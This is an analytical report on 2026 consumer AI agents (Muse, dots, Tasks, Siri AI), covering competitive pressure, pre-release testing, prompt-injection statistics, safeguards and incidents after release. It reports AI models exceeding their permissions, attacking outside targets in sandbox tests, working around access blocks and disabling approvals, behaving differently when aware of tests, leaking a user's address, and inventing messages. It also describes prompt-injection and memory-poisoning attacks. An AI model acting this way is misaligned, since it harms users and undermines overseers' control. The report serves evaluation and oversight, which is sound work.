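By the time of that decision, Muse had become a much larger threat than it was in September. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than three million people were giving it at least one prompt a week only weeks after launch. About a million more used it in some other way. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.2 million American downloads in its first 40 days, something only 11 other apps, most of them games, had ever done.

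People also kept using Muse. In the United States, 30% of those who installed it were still using it after seven days and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). On 16 October, Muse reached 2.5 million daily users, 15% more than a week earlier. These figures are better evidence of use than an App Store ranking, but two weeks is a short time to judge a product that is supposed to learn its owner's habits.

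Meta paid for part of this growth. It spent an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cautions that these percentages don't show how much Meta spent. Meta could also promote Muse in Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, which 3.6 billion people use every day.

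OpenAI and Google were therefore under far more pressure in late October than in the first half of September. Their decisions after mid-October, such as Google's new price and OpenAI's wider release, are more plausible as responses to Muse than the launch of dots is.

### Google's slow start and free agent

Google spent a long time on limited releases. It gave Project Mariner to selected testers in December 2024 and to subscribers to its most expensive plan in May 2025. The agent in Chrome reached a larger group of subscribers in January 2026, and Spark followed in May, about 17 months after the first demonstration of Mariner. Muse launched four months after Spark, so it can't explain why Google released an agent or when it first did so.

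Google's Spark was still in beta in mid-October, but the slowness may have had causes other than caution. Siegler thinks Google clearly should have been the company to build Muse, and partly blames internal chaos and confusion for its failure to do so. A product can stay in testing for months because its makers keep finding dangers, or because several teams are building overlapping products and nobody has decided which to support. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the cause, and only the first kind of delay makes the agent safer.

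The change after Muse was in price, as Google stopped charging in November for an agent that only subscribers had been able to use. Muse had a free tier from its first day, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected that tier to be enough for the great majority of users. Google had little hope of winning those users with a subscriber-only agent.

Google often opens subscriber features to everyone without such a rival, though. Deep Research, a Gemini feature that reads many websites and writes a report, went from subscribers to everyone in about three months, between December 2024 and March 2025. Spark took about six months. Google had good reason to take longer with Spark, because an agent that spends people's money can do more damage than one that writes reports, and the timing can be explained without Muse. Muse plausibly made a free version more urgent, but whether Google would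 otherwise have waited until, say, the following spring is a guess.

Rivals may also have influenced what the agent could do. The Straits Times compares the agent's telephone calls to a feature of Elon Musk's Grok Bot, and its ability to control Macs was a step towards catching up with ChatGPT and Muse. Steele writes that in the November update, Tasks became free on the same day that it gained the power to buy things and telephone businesses. This timing matters for safety because Google had six months of experience with Spark, but much less with ordinary customers using those new powers.

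It still staged the release by country, starting the new features in the United States so it could learn from purchases and calls there before offering them in Japan or India. But the United States is a large market to start with, and a wrong purchase there costs just as much as one elsewhere.

### Apple's early promise and late delivery

Competition affected Apple differently. In June 2024 it promised a Siri that could see what was on the screen, find facts in a user's messages and emails, and act within and across apps. By then, ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half, and investors were asking what Apple would do about AI. That autumn, Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with the new Siri, although customers could not yet use it.

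On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that its work on the Siri features would take longer than it had thought and said it would release them in "the coming year". It withdrew an advertisement that showed them, and customers sued over the marketing. Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, a senior manager on Siri, had told staff that the features worked properly only between two thirds and 80% of the time, which means at least one request in five failed.

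Craig Federighi later said that Apple had a working first version but couldn't make it reliable enough, so it rebuilt Siri on a new design. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, suspected that security was part of the problem, because an assistant that reads private messages and acts in other apps is an ideal target for such attacks. Apple has not confirmed this.

So competition seems to have brought forward Apple's announcement but not the release. Apple accepted a public embarrassment and at least 18 months of further delay rather than ship a poor product on time, which supports its claim to care about quality. Waiting also carried little risk, since few people were likely to give up their iPhones over a missing Siri feature. Releasing an unreliable Siri would have annoyed hundreds of millions of customers at once. OpenAI had no similar hold on its customers when it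 released its early agents, but it also had far fewer of them.

Google then helped end its rival's delay. Their January 2026 agreement let Apple build on Google's Gemini models instead of waiting until its own were good enough. Siri AI reached iPhones that autumn, more than two years after Apple's first promise. Apple's plan gives developers about five months to test custom actions before release, and there is no sign that Apple shortened this period because of Muse or dots.

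The best evidence of pressure inside Apple is still the report that John Ternus wants Federighi to move faster. The report doesn't mention a particular rival, and it concerns the pace of development. Federighi could respond by hiring more people, dropping features or testing less. The job advertisements are consistent with more hiring. Apple's earliest date for a full agent is still the end of 2027, so any loss of caution would show up only then. So far, rivals have changed what Apple wants to build much more than what it has released.

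### How long companies test

Launch dates don't show how much work went into finding faults beforehand. The best-known figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the work. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which was about to come out. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

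The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is the most direct claim on record that competition shortened testing. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a person then testing o3 called the approach "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but there were eight of them, so the report did not depend on one unhappy employee.

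Critics made two further complaints about OpenAI's testing. The company had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them further for a harmful purpose, such as making biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends, and then released a later version. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice.

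OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were practically identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before release. Obsolete also quotes a former employee who "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

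The defence based on automation is partly valid. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent at once, each finishing a task every 15 minutes, completes 96,000 tasks a day. At that rate, the 300,000 faultless tasks needed to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 would take just over three days. But people who invent new prompt injections need weeks to try ideas and build on those that partly work. Some faults also appear only after long use. A dot remembers past conversations and decisions, so a mistake that arises from six months of accumulated preferences can't appear in a test that starts with an empty memory and lasts a few days.

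The few later figures suggest less extreme haste. METR had about three weeks to test o3 before its release and about four to test GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The o3 figure doesn't contradict the Financial Times, because OpenAI gave different testers access at different times. Four weeks is still much less than six months. But it isn't clear that six months should be the standard, since OpenAI had no comparable product to protect in 2022 and GPT-4 was a larger, less predictable advance than many later models.

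All these figures concern models, and an agent needs its own tests. Tests of a model might check whether it lies or can explain how to make a weapon, but testers of an agent also have to check what it does with access to someone's mailbox, a browser and a payment card, and whether its approval prompts appear at the right moments. A company could test a model for six months and the agent built on it for a week. The reverse is also possible. For ChatGPT agent, for example, OpenAI could reuse safeguards that had been in use in Operator for months.

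OpenAI, Google and Apple have not published how many days they spent testing dots, Tasks or Siri AI before release, so outsiders cannot tell whether Muse shortened that time. The length of each limited release is only a rough substitute. Google limited Spark to paying customers for six months before making it free, while OpenAI limited dots to its first subscribers for nine weeks before extending them to Plus. Those periods include customer use as well as the companies' own tests, and a company that studied failures closely for nine weeks could learn more than one that collected complaints for six months.

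OpenAI's revised safety framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company published the revision on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story. Most attention went to its decision to stop counting mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, the subject of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

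In that passage, as in the two-company game, a rival's early release changes what OpenAI thinks it has to do, though the passage attaches conditions. It covers catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The framework sets no minimum testing time for an agent that might send the consultant's remark about fees to her client, so there is no such minimum for a rival's launch to shorten.

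## How well the risks were measured before release

Besides how long a company tested its agent, a careful buyer would want to know which failures the testers tried to cause, how hard they tried and how often they succeeded. OpenAI has published much of this for dots. Its results show large improvements over earlier models, but also some gaps that no test before release could fully close.

### Four kinds of failure

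Apart from plain breakdowns, an agent can go wrong in four ways. It can obey a stranger's hidden instructions (prompt injection), misread what its user wants, do more than the user has allowed, or pass private information to the wrong person. These overlap, since a hidden instruction that makes the agent forward the consultant's bank emails also causes a leak. But testers look for each problem differently, and each kind of test misses different things.

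Testers measure the risk of prompt injection by planting hostile instructions in emails and web pages and counting how often the agent follows them. The results cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and someone could still think of a better one after release.

To catch misreadings, testers write tasks with a known right outcome. For example, they give the agent an email thread with three proposed times, only one of which still stands, and then check the calendar. This is a good way to compare two models, but real instructions don't always have a right outcome that a tester could know. If an agent is booking a consultant's train, only she can say whether she would rather pay £48 for the 7.15 or travel the evening before.

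Testers check whether an agent respects its permissions by setting a limit that stands in the way of the task. Agents are more likely to respect a limit when the user states it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of Astra, the model behind dots, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

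Testers can check for leaks by putting invented secrets in a mailbox and searching for them in everything the agent sends. This works for passwords and account numbers, but less well for something like a consultant's remark about fees, which is harmless in a message to a colleague but damaging in one to the client.

OpenAI tested for misreadings, overstepping and leaks together, without an attacker, in realistic workplace apps for email, messaging, browsing and sales. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the agent should stop and ask. The table shows the share of runs that ended badly for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

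| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Astra did much better than the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's failures but only slightly reduced Astra's, and it did not reduce Astra's leaks. With the policy in place, Astra still made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 of the runs that tested for it. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard, but nobody can tell from the test how much lower.

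Dots have their own confirmation policy. On a harder selection of these tasks, they had a severe failure in 0.84% of runs.

A dot also keeps working for the same person, which creates a risk that tests of single tasks can't reveal. OpenAI therefore gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without anyone saying so. Dots overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten in between. None of these violations was severe, but they included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which is how a remark about fees could reach a client. The longest series had twelve tasks, whereas a dot that has worked for the consultant since September may have handled hundreds.

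When OpenAI changed permissions during a task, Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. However, an agent that fails 16% of the time would pass all 17 about one time in 20. When Astra met a warning or a block, such as an "access denied" message, it tried to find a way around it in 15% to 17% of runs, depending on how much time it had. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that might have stopped it.

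In a simulation, Astra redid 54,218 of OpenAI's past coding tasks. In one, a user had asked for an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra overstepped by giving the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turning off approval for individual actions, and starting it without asking. Only 34 of the tasks produced behaviour that a monitor rated this serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But engineers' coding tasks are a poor sample of what people ask an assistant to do.

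All these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage and found such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Because awareness was so common and the testing so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra still did better than the older model when OpenAI left out the cases with signs of awareness, so the improvement is probably real even if the exact rates are inaccurate.

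### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

A language model receives the developer's rules, the consultant's request and the client's email as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give some parts priority over others, but this is only a learned tendency, and a well-written attack can overcome it. Language models lack the firmer separation available in older software such as databases. A database can receive a command and its data separately, so if someone types a command into the surname box, the database stores it as a surname instead of running it.

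Even perfectly separating the user's instructions from the text an agent reads wouldn't prevent every attack, because a useful agent has to act on some of the requests in that text. If a client emails a consultant to move a meeting to Friday, she wants her agent to do it. She wouldn't want it to act on an equally polite email asking for the next payment to go to a new bank account. The agent has to judge which requests she would agree to, and a clever attacker will make a harmful one look ordinary.

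Writing about its Atlas browser in December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and other tricks played on people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In one example, found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI has since developed GPT-Red, a model that invents such attacks. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Training on these attacks has made OpenAI's new models much more resistant to them. In August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, hidden instructions in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Astra, a month later, was 0.21%. OpenAI dropped two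 of its older injection tests because they had become too easy for recent models.

Testers have also found new forms of attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, produced hidden instructions that copied themselves into an agent's email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could pick them up. Other researchers have planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it survives into later sessions. Cross also mentions a May 2026 paper arguing that the way language models process text may make it impossible to remove their vulnerability to injected instructions. So OpenAI's judgement of a year ago still looks right, although the attacks it described have become much harder to carry out.

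### The attacks on dots

In one of its two tests of dots using GPT-Red, OpenAI ran 100 trials. In each, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks that tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information about the dots' confirmation policy and which tools they could use. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.

In the other test, GPT-Red could revise its email after seeing how the dot responded, then try again. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 series, and none of those worked either. Each attempt went to a dot that had not seen the earlier ones, so the dots couldn't have done well merely by becoming more cautious after the first few.

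These are the strongest published results for any of the three companies' current agents, but they are weaker evidence than 16,600 failed attacks in a row would suggest. If the attacks were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 1 in 5,500 with 95% confidence. But one model wrote all the attacks and sent them in 100 batches. If attacks in the same batch tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 100 trials and rules out only a success rate above about 3% of batches. Astra had also trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

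Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra in coding, computer use and other work with tools. It had collected the attacks in the first half of 2026, so they weren't tailored to Astra. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered many situations besides email, and Astra ran without the extra rules that dots follow.

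Testers inside and outside OpenAI also attacked dots manually, often by posing as colleagues or online services. Dots resisted hidden instructions and hostile attachments, but the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and got better results when it repeated some of the scenarios.

Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI considered the release appropriate because the remaining attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive instruction from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. They were also often hard to reproduce. This argument is reasonable for hobbyist attackers but less reassuring for a criminal group with time to prepare. Users also routinely give permissive instructions, as the consultant did when she told her agent to deal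 with the change and let everyone know.

### From one attempt to many

An agent with a resistance score of 97% or 99% can still be unsafe, because an agent that reads email all day can meet many attacks and an attacker needs only one to work. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, scored 97.13% against indirect injection. The figure comes from a blog called CellCog, which took it from OpenAI's system card. Dots run on Astra, so this isn't their score, but it shows how quickly a small failure rate adds up over many attacks.

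If a model resists each attempt with probability r and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − rⁿ. For GPT-6 Sol, r is 0.9713, so the chance over ten attempts is 1 − 0.9713¹⁰, or about 25%.

| Model | Resistance to one attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
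| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

The increase from 97.13% to 99.79% cuts the chance of at least one successful attack in ten attempts from one in four to one in 50. But even with Astra's score, an attacker still has a good chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, if the attempts really are independent.

Repeated attacks on an AI agent usually aren't independent, so the success rate of a single attack is a poor guide to the risk from many. Superalign, summarising Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, reports that a single attack on an agent working through a computer's screen succeeded about 18% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% within ten tries and nearly 100% within 200. The actual figure after 200 tries was just under 80%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations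 and succeed quickly in others, so repeated attempts add less risk than they would if they were independent. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the figure after 200 tries, but it stayed above 50%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the risk depends heavily on where an agent works.

Other differences from the formula favour the attacker. The scores are averages over many attacks, strong and weak, but a real attacker can discard the weak ones. An email that works on one dot may also work on all of them, so there could be almost no successes or a great many in one day.

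Safeguards outside the model, by contrast, can prevent harm even when the agent obeys a hidden instruction. A separate check may block the action, the user may refuse it, or the agent may have no access to the account the attacker wants. TechRepublic notes that the percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. Most people's mailboxes also contain few such attacks so far. The table is therefore best for comparing models, and the consultant can't use it to estimate how likely her own agent is to harm her.

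### What is known about the models behind Tasks and Siri AI

Tasks runs on a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). An outside result exists for an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) listed an attack success rate of 29.6% for that model, the highest of the five models listed, compared with 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

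That 29.6% can't be assumed to hold for Tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly as badly, but OpenAI's later models became far more resistant within months, and Google may have made similar progress with Gemini 4. The LivePI scores also describe models on their own, without the protections of a finished product. They do show that hidden instructions were still a serious problem for leading models from several companies when Google launched Gemini Spark.

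Siri AI's models derive from Gemini too, but Apple decides what they can do. An attacker who takes control of Siri AI can use only the actions that Apple and the app developers have declared, and the assistant always asks before a destructive one. These restrictions limit the damage from a successful attack, which resistance scores don't measure. How much the confirmation step helps depends on which actions count as destructive. Deleting a folder of photos clearly counts, but forwarding an email may do more harm even though it destroys nothing.

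### Safeguards around the model

Because no model resists every attack, the companies also limit what a compromised or mistaken agent can do. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each dot's cloud computer serves as a sandbox, and the user can pause the dot at any time. Siri AI needs a separate workspace less because it requests actions from apps instead of browsing and clicking itself.

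Sign-ins are a harder problem because an agent can do little without logging in. Dots and Tasks can both use stored passwords. Xcelcor reports that when a user connects the password manager 1Password, OpenAI doesn't show the password to the AI model. A hidden instruction then can't make the dot reveal it. An attacker may still be able to misuse the account, because the dot stays signed in. Users can reduce this danger by limiting which websites the dot's browser can open.

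Google protects payments in a similar way. Tasks pays with tokenised cards, so the shop receives a substitute for the card number. A thief can do much less with the substitute than with the card itself. Tokenised cards don't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing, so Tasks also has budgets and approval prompts. Rijo adds that Tasks sometimes hands the final click back to the user. In the United States, people can also forward single emails to Gemini to act on. This exposes less than giving it access to a whole mailbox, but a forwarded email can still contain a hidden instruction.

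For dots, OpenAI relies heavily on auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. To test it, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots at work so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence where the user permitted it. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of harm. It also replayed 5,000 real requests to see how often the reviewer would block legitimate work. The reviewer generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

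Thirty cases of each kind are too few for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 27 out of 30, its true catch rate could be between about 73% and 98%. The reviewer is also a language model, so text that fools the agent might fool the reviewer too. Still, an attacker has to get past both. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to evade the reviewer after a refusal.

### Why people approve without reading

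Approval prompts make the user the last check, so they work only if the user reads them. If the consultant's agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 3,000 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about every 100 working days. If checking each request properly takes ten seconds, she will spend more than eight hours checking for every mistake she catches. After a few weeks without a wrong request, she will probably start clicking "Approve" as soon as the box appears.

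Users approve a £48 ticket without checking it not only out of laziness but because eight hours of checking would be a bigger loss than the mistake. But a prompt about a ticket looks much like one about sending a client's contract to a stranger, and the habit users form on harmless requests carries over to the dangerous one. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful action look routine, such as a request to send "the updated invoice" to "accounts".

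A more reliable agent can make the habit worse. If only one request in 30,000 is wrong, she has even less reason to read them and is less likely to notice the wrong one. She may still be safer overall because there are fewer mistakes, but the prompt then adds very little to her safety.

Designers can help by having the agent ask for approval less often. If it asked only before payments and before messages to new people, the user might see three requests a day. If the serious mistakes are among these, she would catch one for every 50 minutes of checking, which she might think worth her time. This is the best argument for auto-review, since a machine can check repeatedly without getting worse at it and leave the user only the few decisions that need a person. But some mistakes will get through without anyone seeing them.

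OpenAI's tests of the confirmation policy measure whether the agent avoids harm when it is instructed to ask for confirmation, not whether a busy person would read the question. To find that out, a company would have to watch people use an agent for weeks, slip in some requests that they ought to refuse, and count how many of those they approve.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI's account of dots is unusually detailed for this industry. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of the main survey of agent developers, covers 30 of the most widely deployed agents. Its researchers collected public information, wrote to the developers, and recorded their findings in six categories, including autonomy, evaluation and safety.

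The AI Agent Index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covers, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Thirteen of the 30 had the highest levels of autonomy, and the index counts only four of those with published safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google.

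The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers published known security incidents or concerns for five agents and described weaknesses to prompt injection for two. It also quotes a criticism that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it. This matters because tests of Astra alone would have missed the rise in violations as a dot took on more tasks in a row.

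The figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may test carefully without publishing anything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete most fiercely, yet they disclosed more than most companies in the survey. We would expect the opposite if competition alone explained the lack of disclosure. This doesn't show that competition encourages openness either, because large companies have more staff to write safety reports and more critics asking for them.

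The survey covers agents that came before dots, Tasks and Siri AI. OpenAI has left out information about dots that a buyer could use, including how many people attacked it by hand, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and what vulnerabilities remained at launch. It keeps its full safeguards report private because parts of it could help attackers. That justifies withholding the details of an attack, but a count of successful attempts would give attackers little help. The system card's last listed change dates from 29 September, so its tests came before dots could sign in to websites with saved logins.

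Google acknowledges that Tasks still makes mistakes. The Google results that the survey counted don't show how often it makes them, or how often a hidden instruction in a forwarded email succeeds, because they are for a much older model that could not phone a garage or pay a bill through Tasks.

Results for Gemini don't measure the same risks in Siri AI, because Apple chose Siri AI's permissions and prompts. No public test appears to use the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on dots, Tasks and Siri AI. Apple has the best opportunity to publish figures in time to be useful, since customers won't get apps with custom Siri actions until spring.

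## What went wrong after release and how companies responded

Until someone runs the same tests on every agent, customers' experiences are the best check on the companies' own test results. They are also evidence for or against OpenAI's argument that release reveals problems no earlier test would have found. A failure after release supports that argument only if the company had no good way to foresee it. If staff described the same fault in the week before launch, the company learned little from customers beyond how often the fault occurs and how much they mind it.

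Meta's Muse has by far the best-documented failures of any consumer agent, because Meta employees wrote about them on internal message boards and some of the posts reached Reuters. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) draws on more than two dozen of these posts.

### What Meta knew when it launched Muse

On launch day, Meta published a long account of Muse's safety design, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Meta writes that it assumed the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, which Meta divides in two. The agent works in one part, where it reads emails and web pages that may contain prompt injections. The most sensitive services run in the other, and the agent never sees the user's real passwords. Separate models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

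Any action Muse takes that affects the outside world must also pass a check called Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Axios reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. For purchases, a payment tool built by Stripe gives Muse a single-use card number, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta also offered outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a fault, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

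This design should work well against someone trying to steal passwords. It is weaker when Muse uses its authorized access in a way the user didn't intend, because Sentinel can only compare an action with the permissions on record. If those permissions are broad or ambiguous, Sentinel may allow a harmful action.

Meta knew that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", as Sheasha wrote. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, and one of its employees, Summer Yue, had described on X how an agent built with OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac.

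Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the company delayed Muse's launch in April to make it more secure, and later decided it had reached "the minimum bar we needed to". The delay of about five months is evidence against the simple view that companies race to release first, especially as Google released Spark in the meantime. But employees were still reporting serious faults in launch week.

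Paul described several of the employees' posts on the day Muse came out. In the worst case, an employee asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. NDTV's *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, an earlier version of the same report, also mentions Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. Other complaints were about reliability. One employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out. Another employee, though, found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant".

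Meta didn't respond to Reuters' questions about these incidents, so it is unclear whether it fixed the photo problem before releasing Muse to the public. By then, Meta knew that the agent could access private data in ways its user hadn't agreed to.

### The keyboard sale

Less than three weeks later, Muse gave a stranger the home address of one of its users, the consumer technology reviewer Matt Robb. Robb had let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a keyboard. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of what followed. On a Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied at once in Robb's name, agreed a price and sent Robb's address in Toronto. Usman went there that evening with his wife and daughter.

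*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a message that Muse later wrote to Robb, the user. Usman, the buyer, reached the building at about 9.15pm. At 9.27 Muse told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb did not know that anyone was coming. Usman gave up at 9.38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account, claiming that Robb had "got tied up".

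Neither man lost money, but Usman wasted an evening, including a half-hour drive according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, and a stranger got Robb's address. The same mistake could have been far worse if the buyer had been violent. Usman never agreed to deal with an agent and thought he was writing to Robb throughout. Google's agent identifies itself as an AI when it phones a business, but Muse's messages to Usman gave no indication that software had written them.

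At first, Robb and Meta disagreed about whether Muse had asked for permission. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that Meta's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that neither Singleton's reply nor Robb's screenshots settled what had happened in Robb's case.

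After talking to Singleton, Robb explained most of what had happened. He said that Muse had offered him two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and that he had chosen the second, expecting Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. But his choice let Muse answer all his Marketplace messages using the information he had supplied, which included his address as the pickup location. Muse gave Robb a similar explanation, writing that it had wrongly treated his choice and the pickup location together as permission to send the address. An AI system's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence because the system may have made up a plausible story afterwards, but this one fits what Robb learned from Meta.

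So Muse probably stayed within the permission Robb had given but went well beyond what he meant by it. Meta could have found this out without millions of users, by having a tester list an item, ask a colleague to pose as a buyer, and see whether the seller heard about the visit. A company can't so easily learn from its own staff how a stranger understands the words "Allow Always", and release may have taught Meta something about that.

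Robb said Meta had promised to make the choice clearer, but reports of the case give no date for the change. In the meantime, he told Muse not to share the address again and asked some friends to test whether the instruction worked. According to Bot Mutiny, Muse sent the address to five people.

### Bank balances and a Signal message

In November, a Meta employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides got a message that included the balances of "his" accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Colleagues had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in a conversation the employee didn't recognise, and that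 it booked another employee a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

Muse was either mixing up accounts, which would be a serious breach, or making things up. Meta says many of the suspected mix-ups were inventions and that it had already dealt with them. In early November, a member of the company's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage people between sessions, and that Muse seemed to invent messages in response. The messages tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security, and some people got updates on Bitcoin balances.

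Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the random messages were confirmed as hallucinations but doesn't say who confirmed it. The exact figures don't show which explanation is right, since language models easily invent exact figures. Meta could offer better evidence by checking whether the two balances matched any account a user had connected to Muse and publishing the result.

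If Meta's explanation is correct, the fault came from a feature meant to bring people back to the app, which is what companies compete to do. Meta knew that language models invent things but apparently didn't know that these prompts would make Muse invent bank balances. But its own staff found the problem, and a spokesperson said that employees use different versions of Muse than the public does. Meta could have learned this from its staff without selling Muse to anyone.

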